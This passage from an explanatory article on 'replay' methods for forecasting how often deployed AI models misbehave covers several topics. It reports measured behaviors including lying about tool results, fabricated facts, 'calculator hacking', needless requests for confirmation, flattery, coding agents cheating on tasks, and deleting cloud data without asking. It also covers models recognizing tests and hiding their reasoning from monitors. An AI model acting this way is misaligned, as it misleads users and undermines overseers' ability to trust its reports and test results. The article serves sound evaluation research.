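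GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly deception or evasion, such as making up a tool's results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses the April forecasts.

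After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the simpler methods they had compared with replay. One was entering GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting both mistakes made replay look worse in both comparisons.

### Predicting the direction of change

One of those simpler methods was OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a behavior's live rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

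The difficult prompts don't test for deception, so this comparison covers only nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Replay's successes on extremism were also fragile, because its simulated rates were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000, or one to four replies in a sample of 200,000.

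For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9 of 14, so neither was much better than chance. With all 20 categories included, replay was right on 84% of the larger changes. Replay therefore seems useful for predicting the direction of large changes, but the evidence that it beats difficult prompts is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

### Predicting the rate itself

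OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates for 20 behaviors in each of three releases. Across these 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7.

The correlation between replay forecasts and outcomes overstates how well replay predicts deployed behavior, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others and usually stay that way. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

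| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

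Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which no method based on old rates could have done. But it also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and that rate rose.

The team had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the assumption of no change, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The test scored each forecast by

−[k × ln(p) + (N − k) × ln(1 − p)] / N,

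where p is the forecast rate and k is the number of cases among N live replies. A lower score is better. Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average. Misses on common behaviors cost the most under this rule, so three categories largely decided the result. Replay lost heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and won heavily on lying about tools.

Replay and the assumption of no change also had errors of similar size. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the median error was about 1.5-fold for both. Replay was off by more than a factor of two in five categories, compared with seven for the assumption of no change.

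Williams and colleagues point out that replay was closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold. Companies most need to predict these larger changes, but selecting categories by how much they turned out to change favors replay, because the no-change assumption is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11. Replay was closer in only three of the nine categories that changed less, and nobody knows before a launch which group a behavior will fall into.

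The evidence that replay predicts better than the difficult prompts was somewhat stronger. The researchers converted scores on those prompts into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models. Replay was closer to the deployed rate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

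### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The researchers found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have discovered this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, although nobody had been looking for it. This is good evidence that replay can reveal an unknown problem, but it is only one example, the behavior was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the test.

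For GPT-5.4, replay predicted that the behavior would nearly disappear, falling to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate tripled to 35.2.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment, once these existed. In the notation from the previous section, the error of a forecast is the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / live rate = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / live rate] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

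The ratio of r(5.4 → 5.4) to the live rate compares GPT-5.4 with itself on its own traffic, so any departure from 1 beyond noise measures the mismatch between the replay environment and the live product. The ratio of r(5.4 → 5.2) to r(5.4 → 5.4) isolates the effect of the prefixes, because the model and the replay environment stay fixed. A forecast can be right by luck if the two errors cancel, for example if the environment halves the rate and the old prefixes double it.

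The old prefixes changed none of GPT-5.4's rates by more than about 2.5-fold. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser, so it will be especially sensitive to how the replay sets up that tool. The prefixes were less likely to cause large errors because the newer model succeeded the older one within months and served the same product.

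That balance may not hold for every release. The study also lists simulated rates for the older model in each pair, which appear to come from replaying it on its own traffic. The forecast for violent wrongdoing by GPT-5.2 was 6.2 per 100,000, but the live rate was 24.9. Replaying the model on its own prefixes apparently gave 26.2. If the listed rates do come from such replays, the prefixes caused nearly all of this fourfold error and the environment almost none.

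A company can correct the forecast by multiplying the old model's live rate by the ratio of the new model's replayed rate to the old model's, with both replayed on the same prefixes. For hate, this gives 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3 ≈ 31 per 100,000, which is closer to the actual 39 than the original forecast of 25. Over the nine disallowed-content categories, the correction would have reduced the median error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold. It works only when the environment distorts both models' replayed rates by the same factor, which is unlikely if the new model uses a poorly simulated tool much more than the old one did.

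### Drift during a deployment

Rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, so in a before-and-after comparison, ordinary drift can look like an effect of the new model. Replaying both models on prefixes from the same weeks avoids this.

Some of the measured drift is probably noise. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A behavior that occurs 11 times per 100,000 replies would appear about three times in a week's sample and could easily appear once in one week and six times in another.

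Drift also makes forecasting harder. The researchers drew prefixes from the entire previous deployment and later concluded that using only the most recent weeks might have been better. However, a short window misses seasonal changes, such as the start of a school term.

### Simulating tools

Coding agents are harder to replay because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. To avoid real side effects, Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses.

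The test used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, limited to those where the full state of the code could be recovered. GPT-5.5 continued tasks that GPT-5.4 had carried out, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A GPT-5.4 judge then saw the original run and the simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one.

Without aids, the simulated run passed as real 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator:

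- the original run, so that an identical call would get the same result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

With all of these, the simulated run passed as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. The original run helps less when the new model takes a different approach, because the simulator then has to invent more of the responses.

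A score near 50% shows only that a particular judge could not tell simulated runs from real ones, and another judge might be able to. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulated runs of GPT-5.6 Sol passed as real 42% of the time with the newer Sol as the judge. The simulator may have become less realistic or the judge more perceptive.

A more direct test compares how often a model misbehaves in replay and in reality. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, its misbehavior rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is the easiest case for the simulator because the same model produced the original runs.

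### Published forecasts

OpenAI now regularly includes replay in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the method experimental and acknowledges significant biases in some estimates. It predicts a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies.

In July, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its simulations found no significant difference in harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of that sixfold gap must come from changes in the measurement. The company said these changes made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, and promised to prioritize such checks. A forecast is much less useful for holding a company to account if the company can't later compare it with the outcome. Freezing the old pipeline and running it once more after the launch would make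 that comparison possible.

The July forecasts had two other improvements. OpenAI compared the new model's simulation with the old model's, so that shared errors would cancel. It also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and published the errors. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content, where most errors were consistent with noise, and 1.5-fold for deception and similar behavior, where several were too large to be noise. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a 40% fall in harmful mental-health replies. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple tests, so in 20 independent comparisons it would expect about two false alarms.

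Replaying internal coding tasks suggested that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's use inside OpenAI provided a partial check on this forecast and found increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from a nearly finished version of Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based entirely on an older model's traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misalignment, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Even if no task was flagged for both models, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 19 to 59 flags, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about its internal use of Astra and warns that outside customers' tasks may differ.

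No other laboratory appears to have published replay forecasts alongside the rates it later saw in deployment. The evidence for the method's accuracy therefore comes from one company studying its own models, with data that outsiders can't inspect.

### Whether models recognize a replay

Replay uses real conversations, so it should contain fewer signs of a test than prompts written for testing. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from a test. Monitors searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment and, separately, for any thoughts about graders or oversight.

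| GPT-5.2 | Live traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The middle row covers only alignment tests because the monitor found no such statements in ability tests. The judge mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook live conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

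Results for newer models are mixed. In ordinary chat, GPT-5.4's reasoning mentioned being tested at a rate of 2.2 per 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 2.7. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports "vanishingly low" rates of reasoning about graders or oversight in replays of both chat and coding.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original runs, so 0.76% may not be Astra's own rate in real use. OpenAI therefore gives more weight to its realism test, in which simulated runs passed as real 42.6% of the time. But that test measures what a judge can detect by comparing two finished runs, not whether Astra recognizes a simulation during a run. The same system card also reports nearly identical rates of reasoning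 about graders or oversight in live and replayed traffic, so its measures give conflicting results. Monitoring Astra's own live coding runs for awareness of being tested would give a better comparison.

Replay probably still looks less like a test to Astra than conventional evaluations do. In scenarios built by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how much it was allowed to reason.

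A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse depending on what it thinks the test measures, so this awareness could bias the forecast in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect explanations moving its performance in opposite directions.

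When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. This is good evidence that openly stated suspicion doesn't explain Astra's lower rate. The comparison can't rule out suspicion that never appears in the reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

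### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replayed rates differed from live rates by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold when using recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would do better on a given behavior were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough for rough screening but too unreliable to settle a comparison between two similar models.

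*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Across behaviors, forecasts correlated with live rates at 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. With WildChat data, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at close to its live rate, even though the models that wrote the original WildChat replies came out long before the behavior first appeared.

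The forecasts were much worse for six behaviors involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so there were few opportunities for such behavior.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on deception and similar behavior from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a grader can't tell from a confident answer alone that the model had doubts.

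WildChat also allows comparisons between different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 Thinking mark any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

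This agreement could mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also matters in high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious alternative, that common failures such as inventing facts or giving in too easily drive both scores. Release dates may also contribute, since newer models tended to do better on both measures. An OpenAI judge might also score other OpenAI models too leniently. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

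These results don't show how often the other companies' models misbehave in their own products. The 2.44-fold error comes from comparing WildChat forecasts with ChatGPT's live traffic, and WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models. WildChat may represent other companies' users less well, and only those companies have the traffic needed to check.

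## Separating the model from the product surface and the persona

People reach a model through a product surface, such as a chat app, a voice mode, a coding tool or an API. The surface can change results as much as a new model does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark when the benchmark's makers, ARC Prize, ran it in their own harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its actions). The same model scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness. These scores measure ability, but flattery and deception can also depend on what the surrounding software tells a model and lets it do.

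### What changes with the surface

| Part of the surface | How it can change a behavior rate | What replay can do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A request for warmth can raise flattery | Reproduce it, if the analyst has the text |
| Tools | A model with a browser can misuse it, as in calculator hacking | Simulate them, with some error |
| Memory | Notes about a user's hopes can invite agreement | Restore it, if the log kept it |
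| Reasoning budget | A model that reasons longer may notice a mistake before it replies | Set it to the same level |
| Filters | A filter can block a harmful reply that the model wrote | Grade replies before and after filtering |
| Interface | People may ask a voice mode one question at a time and a text box several | Keep the messages fixed, but not show how people would have written elsewhere |
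| Audience | A companion app attracts more personal chats | Give every model the same prefixes |

Users can change some of these settings. In Codex, OpenAI turns network access off and limits file edits to the user's workspace by default, but users can loosen these restrictions. The log therefore has to record each task's settings as well as the product name.

The weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds to a context, can also differ between surfaces. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further on coding tasks. Comparing GPT-5 in ChatGPT with GPT-5-Codex in Codex would mean comparing different weights as well as different surfaces.

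### The weights and the product

"The model" can mean the weights alone or the whole product, and each meaning has its own estimand. For the weights, the analyst keeps the surface fixed and estimates how much the behavior rate changes when B's weights replace A's. For the product, the analyst compares A and B, each on its own surface. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) similarly distinguishes "model-level" safety measures, such as specialized training, from "product-level" measures.

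Someone choosing between two apps needs to compare the products, while a developer who will write their own system prompt needs to compare the weights, preferably under that prompt. The weights can't be measured by themselves, because no surface is neutral. Even an empty system prompt is a condition, and few users of a chat app ever encounter it. The results of a well-controlled comparison may still not hold on another surface. For example, the simulation in which OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol covered only Codex tasks, so the two could compare differently in ChatGPT.

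Comparisons between companies often change the model and the product at the same time. Endor Labs, a software security company, checked coding agents for cheating, running OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. It confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Claude Fable 5.1, 38 by Claude Opus 5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. It notes that Codex's sandbox removes easy ways to cheat, such as finding the fix in the code's version history or fetching it from the web. The results are useful to someone choosing between these two products, but they don't show which model is more prone to cheating, because Astra might have cheated in Claude Code and the Claude models might have cheated less in Codex.

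### Replaying every combination

To separate the two effects, the analyst can use a factorial design, replaying the same prefixes with each model under each system prompt. With two models and two prompts, every prefix gets four replies.

Suppose that one prompt comes from a companion app and asks for warmth, while the other comes from a work assistant and asks for frank criticism. These are invented rates of flattery:

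| | Companion prompt | Work prompt | Work minus companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 4% | −8 points |
| Model B | 8% | 6% | −2 points |
| B minus A | −4 points | +2 points | |

The average model effect is (−4 + 2) / 2 = −1 point, and the average surface effect is (−8 − 2) / 2 = −5 points. The interaction is the amount by which the model effect changes between surfaces:

2 − (−4) = 6 points.

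Replacing A with B would reduce flattery in the companion app and increase it in the work assistant. The average of −1 applies only to an even mix of the two. If a share s of the traffic uses the companion prompt, the model effect is

−4 × s + 2 × (1 − s) = 2 − 6s.

That gives −2.8 points when s is 80% and +0.8 points when s is 20%. A report of "the model's effect" is incomplete unless it names the surfaces, because they can reverse the effect's sign.

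Because of the interaction, the gap between two products can also be split in more than one valid way, as in the DALL-E experiment. Suppose A is available only in the companion app and B only in the work assistant. Even on identical prefixes, their rates would be 12% and 6%. If we change the model first and then the prompt, the model accounts for −4 points of the 6-point fall and the prompt for −2. If we change the prompt first, the prompt accounts for −8 points and the model for +2. Publishing all four rates is better than choosing one split.

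If the four labels on each prefix are independent, detecting an interaction takes four times as many prefixes as detecting an average model effect of the same size. With the rates above and 80% power, the analyst would need about 600 prefixes to detect the 6-point interaction. A 1-point interaction would take about 21,500, compared with about 5,400 for a 1-point average model effect.

If all the prefixes come from the companion app, the work-prompt column shows how each model would treat companion users under a work prompt, which may be of little interest. Using prefixes from both products gives eight rates and separates the effect of the audience from the effect of the prompt. Some prefixes won't transfer. For example, a request to fix "the second file" makes no sense in an app that can't open files. As in any replay, the new prompt changes only the next reply.

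Two settings each for the system prompt, tools, memory, reasoning budget and filters would give 2⁵ = 32 surfaces, or 64 combinations with two models. The analyst can assign one combination to each prefix at random instead of generating all 64 replies. About half of the replies will then come from each model, and about half from each setting of a given feature, so every average effect can still be estimated from all the data. The estimates for particular combinations will be much less precise.

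### The same instructions in different models

The same system prompt may affect two models differently. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that Astra writes more concisely by default, so OpenAI suggests that developers revisit prompts that ask for concise answers. An instruction that made an older model's replies a sensible length might make Astra's too short. A company replacing one model with another would probably rewrite the prompt, so it may want to compare each model under the prompt it would actually use. The results of that comparison also depend on the skill of whoever wrote the prompts.

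OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI was concerned about these omissions, and instructions it added in Codex substantially reduce them.

In a study of the weights, the omissions would count as a step backward, but Codex users would see fewer of them than the tests suggest. OpenAI also released the models through its API, where developers write their own instructions and may not think to ask for what the models omit. To find out whether the new models are still worse than GPT-6 Astra inside Codex, an analyst would have to run both generations with and without the added instructions. The instructions might improve GPT-6 Astra just as much, leaving the gap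 unchanged, or GPT-6 Astra might have little room to improve, narrowing the gap.

### Voice and text in ChatGPT

A system prompt is easy to vary in replay, but a voice mode also changes how people talk and which people use it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this with both platform data and a randomized trial. They used automated classifiers to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user by a pet name.

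| | Platform data | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations compared | 398,707 | 31,857 |
| Who chose voice or text | The user | The researchers, at random |
| Who chose the topic | The user | The researchers, for two of the three task groups |
| Emotional cues | Most were 3 to 10 times as common in voice | The assistant's cues were most common in text |
| Heavy use | Went with signs of dependence | Went with signs of dependence |

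Trial participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each was assigned to text, a "neutral" voice or an "engaging" voice, and separately to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

Much of the platform gap between voice and text could come from the audience, if people who want company prefer to talk aloud. ChatGPT had two voice modes at the time. Standard Voice Mode transcribed speech, had a text model reply and read the reply aloud, while Advanced Voice Mode used one model that handled audio directly. In the platform data, both showed far more emotional cues than text did, and the standard mode showed slightly more than the advanced one. The audio model's weights are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

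The trial leaves open whether the whole gap comes from who chooses voice. Nearly 70% of its participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so it mostly measured the effect on newcomers, and people who seek out voice may respond differently. Assigned topics also kept many participants from using voice as they otherwise might have, such as to talk about their day. The size of the platform gap is also uncertain, because a conversation counted as emotional if a single message did, which favors whichever mode has longer conversations.

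The trial also varied the system prompt along with the interface. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the full report, states that both voices had custom system prompts, while text had ChatGPT's default behavior. A factorial design would have included text with the neutral and engaging prompts. Without those groups, we can't tell whether text produced more emotional cues because it was text or because of the default prompt. Because of platform limits, participants in the voice groups could also use text, which would tend to shrink the measured differences.

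Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study. The smallest of the nine groups ended with 99 people and the average was 109, so dropout doesn't seem to have been much higher in any one group. The kinds of people who dropped out may still have differed between groups.

Heavy users showed more signs of dependence both in the trial and on the platform, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers randomized the mode and the topic, but not how long people chatted. In both settings, people who were already becoming dependent may have chatted longer.

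The trial's main results also adjust for daily use, which is a problem because use itself differed between the groups. It averaged 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. After this adjustment, Fang and colleagues found that people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people in the text group. The differences were small, with regression coefficients for dependence of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5.

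If voice keeps people talking and longer use increases dependence, adjusting for usage time removes that harm from the estimate. It also compares different kinds of people. Six minutes a day was about average with the engaging voice but unusually long with text, so the text users who chatted that long may have been more attached to the chatbot from the start. Fang and colleagues also fitted models in which the effect of voice could vary with usage time, and found that its advantages faded with longer use, but those models have the same problem. A company deciding whether to offer voice needs the difference between the randomized groups, unadjusted for usage time.

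### Personas chosen beforehand

A persona is a character or style that a model adopts. A user may select one from a menu, write one in custom instructions or draw one out over many turns.

A persona that the user chose before the model wrote anything is part of the input. The analyst can give both models the same persona description and treat it as another factor in the replay. People may have picked a model because it plays a certain character well, but this doesn't bias the comparison of replies.

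The trial's two voices are examples of personas assigned by researchers. Both used Advanced Voice Mode, but the neutral voice was prompted to be professional and the engaging voice to be more responsive and expressive. The engaging prompt led the assistant to produce more emotional cues than the neutral one, but users' own messages didn't show the same pattern.

There is less evidence about personas that users write themselves. Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of voice who had custom instructions with those who didn't, and found no meaningful difference in emotional cues. But people also use custom instructions to state their job or ask for shorter answers, so the average could easily hide a difference among the few who write a companion character.

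A model's behavior can partly cause the instructions that users write. For example, a user who is tired of A's praise may add "don't flatter me" to their settings. An analyst can still hold that instruction fixed when comparing the next reply. But in a month-long test of A against B, adjusting for instructions written during the month would hide how much A had annoyed users.

### Personas that emerge in conversation

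A persona that develops over many turns depends on both the user and the model. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to A or B, and a devoted-companion persona develops in some conversations. The rates are again invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations where the persona emerges | 30% | 10% |
| Flattery when it emerges | 40% | 40% |
| Flattery when it doesn't | 5% | 5% |
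| Flattery overall | 15.5% | 8.5% |

Model A flatters users 7 percentage points more often, entirely because it adopts the companion persona more often. An analyst who compared only conversations with the same persona would find no difference in flattery between the models.

The adjustment can also introduce a new bias. If A takes on the companion role at the first hint and B only after repeated requests, B's companion conversations will come from more insistent users. Any model may flatter those users more, which would make B look worse than A in companion conversations.

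Evaluators can seldom tell from logs alone whether the user or the model started an emotional exchange. Phang and colleagues found that the assistant used pet names more than twice as often with the heaviest voice users as with a random sample of voice users. When they followed about 6,000 heavy users for up to three months, most changed little, but emotional cues became more or less frequent for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model's behavior or events in users' lives had caused these changes.

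Replay can narrow this down if the analyst cuts the same conversation at more than one point. A prefix that ends with the user's first hint ("you're the only one who gets me") shows how often each model takes up the companion role. A prefix that ends twenty messages later shows how each model behaves once the role is established. In the invented example, the first test would probably favor B and the second would show no difference. Neither test would reproduce the full 7-point gap, because the gap also depends on how users respond to each model between the two cuts.

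## Combining self-selected logs, a small experiment and replay

Replay shows what each model would write, but not how users would react. A randomized experiment measures reactions without self-selection, but it usually covers few users and few models. An ordinary log holds far more ratings, but they all come from people who chose their own model. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis combine the three. They prove that replay and the experiment are enough to recover how users would rate each model on average, so the log is needed only to reduce estimation error.

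### The identification result

Let r*(x, m) be the expected score that users in the experiment give to reply m in context x. The value of model a in context x is then

value(a, x) = average of r*(x, m) over the replies m that a writes when replayed on x.

Suppose all users ask for a summary of the same article, and half of them rate generously and half strictly. Model A writes a short summary 90% of the time and model B 20% of the time. In the log, 80% of the generous users choose A and 80% of the strict users choose B.

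| Summary | Generous users approve | Strict users approve | Average in the experiment | Average in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| Long | 90% | 50% | 70% | 61% |

Both kinds of user prefer long summaries. The log suggests the opposite because most of the short summaries went to generous users.

The scores from the experiment give A 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 = 61% and B 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 70 = 68%. The scores from the log would give A 67% and B 62%, which reverses the ranking.

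Because the experiment randomizes A and B, their average ratings can be compared directly, but with 100 ratings each, that comparison has a standard error of about 6.7 points, nearly as large as the true gap of 7. The scoring rule uses all 200 ratings to estimate how much people prefer long summaries, and replay shows how often each model writes one. Combining them reduces the standard error to about 4.7 points, as if the experiment had twice as many ratings. It also gives a value for a model that no user has rated, such as 65% for a model C that writes short and long summaries equally often. Both results assume that length is the only thing about a summary that affects its rating.

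### The assumptions and the proof

The theorem makes five assumptions:

- A1: In the experiment, the choice of model doesn't depend on the user's hidden traits once the context is fixed.
- A2: A replayed model writes each reply with the same probability as it would live.
- A3: A given user, reading a given reply in a given context, would score it the same way on average in the log, in the experiment and after a launch, whichever model wrote it.
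- A4: Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's hidden traits don't affect the reply.
- A5: The experiment's contexts have the same distribution as the contexts that the analyst wants to average over.

The proof has four steps.

1. By A1, the assigned model carries no information about the user beyond what is in the context. By A4, neither does the reply. People who saw a short summary in the experiment are therefore the same mix of generous and strict users as people who saw a long one, and r* reflects the text instead of its audience.
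2. The value of model a in context x is the average score if everyone in that context got a. This equals the average, over the replies a would write, of the score each reply would get. By A2, replay produces those replies in the right proportions.
3. By A3, and because the mix of users is the same, the score each reply would get is r*(x, m). This gives the formula above.
4. Averaging over the experiment's contexts gives the model's overall value, and A5 makes this the value for the population of interest.

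The first step fails in the log because users chose their models. If only A5 fails, the analyst can still reweight the contexts, as long as the experiment included every kind of context that matters.

### How well the assumptions fit chat

The theorem identifies r* only for replies that could have appeared in the experiment. This condition is easy to meet with two kinds of summary, but a replayed answer in free text will almost never match a rated one word for word. The analyst has to fit a scoring model that generalizes from rated replies to similar ones, and random assignment doesn't guarantee that the model will generalize well. If model C makes a kind of mistake that A and B never made, the scoring model may give those replies higher scores than users would.

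In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a test for this problem. They had five configurations of language models answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A cheap judge model scored the answers, and GPT-5 supplied a small number of more trusted labels. They calibrated the judge on labels for one configuration, then checked whether the calibrated scores were right on average for each of the others. The calibration held for three of them but failed for the fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful and whose scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

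A company could run the same audit with users' ratings, but it would reliably catch only large errors. With 200 ratings of a new model and approval near 60%, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 10 percentage points. The audit also requires showing the new model's replies to some users, which gives up part of the advantage of replay.

Missing memory or tool results violate A2 because the replayed model lacks information that the live model had. If the missing memory reflects traits that affect ratings, A4 fails too. A3 fails if users see the model's name or if one model's replies appear faster than another's.

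The theorem also assumes that every reply in the experiment gets a score. If strict users rate only the replies that annoy them, the experiment's scores will be biased despite the random assignment.

The theorem's most serious restriction is that it covers only a single exchange. A4 fails over a whole conversation because, for example, a lonely user may draw a warmer conversation out of any model and also rate it more highly. The analyst can still score the next reply to a recorded prefix, with the usual limits of replay.

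### How far to trust the log

Once the experiment and replay have made the comparison valid, the remaining problem is noise. An analyst with only a few hundred randomized ratings may get a better scoring model by also using data from the log, even if the log is biased. Jin and Syrgkanis compare several ways to do this.

The most cautious method is to fit the scoring model to the randomized ratings alone. At the other extreme, the analyst fits it to the log alone and accepts the bias.

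The analyst can use side information in the log to learn a representation that compresses each context and reply into a short list of numbers. The analyst then uses only the experiment to estimate how those numbers relate to ratings. This leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, but the method can't recover information lost in the compression.

Another method starts with the log's scoring model, f, and uses the experiment to estimate its errors:

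corrected score = f(x, m) − estimated error(x, m).

*Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) introduced this approach and demonstrated it on data from a large educational experiment. The approach works best when the log's bias follows a simpler pattern than the ratings do.

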